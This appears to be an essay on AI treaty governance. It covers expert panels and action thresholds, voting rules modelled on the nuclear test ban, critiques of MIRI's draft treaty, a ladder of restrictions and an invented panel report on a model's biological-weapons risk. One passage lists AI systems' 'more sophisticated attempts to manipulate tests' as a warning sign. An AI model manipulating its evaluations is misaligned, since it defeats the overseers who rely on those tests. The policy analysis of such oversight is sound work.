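A government can rationally act on a minority view when the action threshold is low. Suppose four experts put the chance of a crossing at 2 percent and a fifth puts it at 90 percent. The government thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that the fifth expert is the one to believe. Its own estimate is then 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 2, or 6.4 percent. That is above the action threshold, which is 5 percent if a missed crossing would be 19 times as bad as a needless restriction.

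However, the ruling is narrower than a treaty would need. It lets a government protect its own people from a product but does not oblige other governments to do the same. By analogy, one worried state could keep a foreign model out of its market based on a dissent, but it could not make the developer's home state halt the training.

### Thirty votes to look

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, has voting rules that are a useful model. Nobody has used them in a real case because the treaty has never entered into force. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), technical staff collect and analyse data from monitoring stations, and states decide what the data mean. An Executive Council of 51 states would have 96 hours to decide on a request for an inspection, and approval would require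 at least 30 votes.

The state that asks for the inspection and the state it suspects may speak but not vote. If both sit on the Council, supporters need 30 of the remaining 49 votes. An abstention counts against the inspection, as it does in the EU panel's votes on alerts.

An inspection needs the Council's approval to start, but it then continues unless a majority of the Council, 26 states, votes to stop it. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days. They begin with the least intrusive methods and need a separate majority vote to drill.

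The inspection report contains factual findings, and inspectors' "differing observations" may be attached. The Council then considers whether a violation has occurred. It usually decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all members, or 34 votes, so finding a violation takes more votes than ordering an inspection. An AI treaty could also set a higher threshold for finding a violation, since a mistaken inspection does far less harm than a mistaken accusation.

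The Council can also penalize frivolous or abusive requests for inspections, to discourage them. It can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, or suspend its right to ask for inspections or to sit on the Council. Because these penalties are for abuse, a state that asked in good faith but was wrong should not face them.

### What published AI drafts say about disputes

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until they can make it safe. Their draft mostly limits computing power. It bans new training runs above 10^24 operations and requires permission and monitoring for those above 10^22. They argue that numerical caps head off disputes about vague wording, and they cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. But the dispute over Soviet tests showed that states can agree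 on a numerical limit and still disagree about whether someone has crossed it. Inspectors inside a data centre, though, could probably count operations much more accurately than seismologists could measure a distant explosion.

The draft still relies on judgments about capability elsewhere, since its technical body can pause a training run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft does not define "worrisome", and its articles on governance, training, disputes and technical reviews contain no rule for disagreement among the body's own experts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, leaves open how to design such a body because that is mainly a political question.

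The draft does have rules for disagreement between states. Its Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China.

| Decision | What it needs | Result of a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban: start an inspection | 30 of 51 votes | No inspection |
| Nuclear test ban: continue an inspection | No vote | The inspection continues |
| Scher and colleagues: start a declared training run above 10^22 operations | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors | No training |
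| Scher and colleagues: inspect a suspected secret site | Consensus of the Executive Council | No inspection |
| Scher and colleagues: pause a training run | An order from the technical body, which either Council member can veto | The run continues if one member vetoes the pause |

A deadlock thus stops a developer that has declared its training run, but prevents action against one that has hidden it. When a measure needs consensus, the state with the highest action threshold (the probability at which it is willing to act) decides the outcome, whereas when any state can withhold permission, the state with the lowest threshold does. If a measure needs 30 of 51 votes, it passes once the probability reaches the thirtieth-lowest threshold.

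The draft also uses nearly the same standard for very different steps. "Credible information" is enough to consider an inspection, and "credible evidence" allows a state to take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. The state can act before the Executive Council reviews its action. A mistaken strike could start a war, so a strike should require far stronger evidence than an inspection. Otherwise, a government that wanted to strike could cite a single expert's dissent as its credible evidence.

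MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft's procedures for disputes, amendment and withdrawal as alternatives to military conflict. They would have to be quick to serve that purpose. A state accused of a violation must respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But the Council must then agree, and the draft has no fallback if its two members can't.

These are early drafts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that it is illustrative and that its writers are not well versed in international law. The missing rules could be added without changing the rest.

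### A ladder of measures

Governments can choose measures between doing nothing and a full ban. Each measure has its own costs, and so its own action threshold. In the invented example below, each step adds to the ones above it, so the costs and losses shown are only the extra costs it brings and the extra losses it prevents.

| Added measure | Added cost if the model has not crossed | Added loss prevented if it has | Action threshold | Experts above it |
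|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tests | 1 | 49 | 2% | All five |
| Tighter security and monitoring | 4 | 76 | 5% | All five |
| Access for vetted users only | 20 | 80 | 20% | A, B and C |
| Suspension of use and further training | 60 | 40 | 60% | A, B and C |

Suspension prevents less additional harm than vetting because the earlier steps have already removed much of the danger. All five experts' estimates support the first two measures, so states could take them at once. The experts' disagreement affects only the last two, vetted access and suspension. Their mean estimate of 56 percent is high enough for vetted access but just too low for suspension, while their median of 80 percent is high enough for both. Whether the company has to suspend the model would therefore depend on whether states use the mean or the median. It would be safer to let the mean trigger the first three steps and to require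 a vote of states for suspension, with 60 percent as a guide.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would place the first steps even earlier. Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the body that sets global rules against money laundering, proposes that states agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, or more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. If these signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or pause before a model gained the dangerous ability. A panel could support this by also reporting the probability that the developer's next model will gain that ability, although its members may disagree even more about a model that doesn't exist yet.

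The ladder limits what a few members can gain by exaggerating. If D and E both answered zero, the mean would still be 51 percent, so they could not remove the access limits. But if A, B and C all answered 99 percent, the mean would rise to 64 percent, above the guide for suspension, which is another reason to leave suspension to a vote. Small changes matter when the mean is close to a step. For example, a five-member panel's mean drops from 21 percent to below 20 if one member lowers an estimate by six points. But a member gains less by moving the mean across one of several small steps than across a single large one.

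Developers will also try to influence the results. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to meet the conditions for relaxing limits, whatever the purpose of those conditions, and others to try to keep the limits in place. If a suspension has a fixed expiry date, a developer can use the time to prepare a larger training run. A suspension should therefore cover preparations too, or end when the developer passes a named test.

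**Delay.** Waiting for the next test is a decision to leave the model unrestricted until then. Suppose the test takes six weeks, a restriction for that period costs a tenth of *C*, and half of *L* is at stake because someone could steal the model and nobody could get it back. With *L* = 4*C*, the threshold for the six-week restriction is 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or about 5 percent, compared with 20 percent for a lasting one. All five experts are above 5 percent, so a state could use any of their estimates to justify restricting the model until the test is done, even though they disagree about a lasting restriction.

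Delay can also make later control harder. Under the plan in *The Closing Window* (2026), states would limit the training of new models but let people keep running existing ones, which the paper does not regard as catastrophically dangerous. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, states would also have to monitor how people ran it, even on small clusters of chips.

Interim measures should therefore start automatically and stay in force unless states vote to lift them, just as an inspection already under way under the nuclear test ban continues unless states vote to end it. Similarly, Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body tighten limits on computing power immediately when waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

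**Deadlock.** Automatic steps solve part of the deadlock problem because they stay in place when the decision body is divided. Suspension would still need a vote, and the states in the dispute should not take part in it. But the United States or China could ignore a vote it had lost, and Finke assumes that the main penalty for a great power would be damage to its reputation. This is presumably why Scher and colleagues give both countries a veto. A possible compromise is to have every state consent to the lower steps when it joins, and to accept that suspending a great power's leading model will need that power's cooperation.

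### The case for a plain yes or no

Companies and courts need to know whether a rule applies. A developer can't tell from a finding of "56 percent, but divided" what it must do, and basing a legal duty on such a figure encourages lawsuits over a few percentage points. Finke lists verifiability among the qualities of a good condition for relaxing limits, meaning that everyone can tell when a developer has met the condition.

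Somebody has to turn uncertain evidence into a yes or no, and doing so requires an action threshold. If the panel does it, each member may use a different threshold without saying so. Two experts who both think a crossing is 30 percent likely could then vote opposite ways because one worries more about false alarms. Finke accepts that verifiability usually trades off against accuracy, and puts accuracy first if governments take the danger from AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s.

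The developer can get a clear answer without the panel inventing one. The panel reports probabilities, the treaty specifies which measures follow from them, and the decision body issues an order, such as that only vetted users may use the model until a given date. The company can comply with the order without knowing what each expert thought.

### The case for precaution

If a missed crossing could kill millions of people, waiting until most experts are convinced seems reckless, because the harm from a pandemic can't be reversed and a company can recover from a needless delay. On this view, states should restrict a model whenever a qualified expert makes a credible case that it has crossed, and the developer should have to show that it hasn't. The rule itself would often support a restriction when *L* is more than 99 times *C*, because the action threshold is then below 1 percent.

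However, very low thresholds let the most worried member decide the outcome. On a panel of five with a threshold of 1 percent, one member who says 6 percent keeps the model restricted even if the other four say zero. False alarms would also be common. Suppose 20 models each have a 6 percent chance of having crossed, and a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a needless restriction. States should restrict all 20. On average, 18.8 of those restrictions would be needless, doing 18.8*C* of harm, and the other 1.2 would prevent 22.8*C* of harm. The policy is worthwhile on those numbers, but governments that mostly see false alarms may leave the treaty before a real crossing occurs.

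Restrictions can also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI abilities, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian rule. A suspended model might also have helped to defend computer networks or develop vaccines. These losses belong in *C*, and they grow with the length and breadth of a restriction. Precaution is therefore easiest to justify for the steps at the bottom of the ladder, which cause small losses and can be reversed. States should demand stronger evidence for suspension, and much stronger evidence for force.

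### A sample report

The invented report below uses the five experts and the ladder of measures. The post-trial figures come from applying Bayes' rule to each expert's estimate of whether the model would help a novice.

| Report to the decision body | Model X, biological-weapons threshold |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model do the laboratory-planning task, and would that materially help a novice? A crossing requires both. |
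| Likelihood of a crossing | 56 percent (mean of five estimates). The panel is divided, and no member holds this view. |
| Individual estimates | A 90%, B 85%, C 80%, D 15%, E 10%. They already allow for weaknesses in the evidence. The annex gives the members' first estimates, from before the discussion. |
| Agreed | The model can almost certainly do the planning task (95–97%). |
| Disputed step | Would this materially help a novice? A, B and C: 83–93%. D and E: 10–15%. |
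| Dissent by D and E [names, nationalities] | "In earlier trials, most novices failed in handling materials, which the model cannot do for them. If the next trial finds material help, we will raise our estimates of a crossing to 72 and 61 percent." |
| Reply by A, B and C [names, nationalities] | "Most handling failures followed a step done in the wrong order, which the model corrects. If the trial finds no help, we will lower our estimates to 71, 60 and 49 percent." |
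| Next test | A six-week supervised trial with novices. It has an 80 percent chance of detecting real help and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The panel's mean would rise to 84 percent if the trial found help and fall to 37 percent if it did not. |
| Measures under the treaty | In force now unless states vote to lift them: more tests, tighter security, vetted users only. Suspension needs a vote, and the mean is below the 60 percent guide. It would be above the guide if the trial found help. If not, the access limits would stay. |
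| Public version | Omits the names of the biological agents. D and E have approved the wording of their dissent and state that the omission does not weaken it. |
| Expiry | 90 days from today, or earlier if new scaffolding changes the model's test results. |
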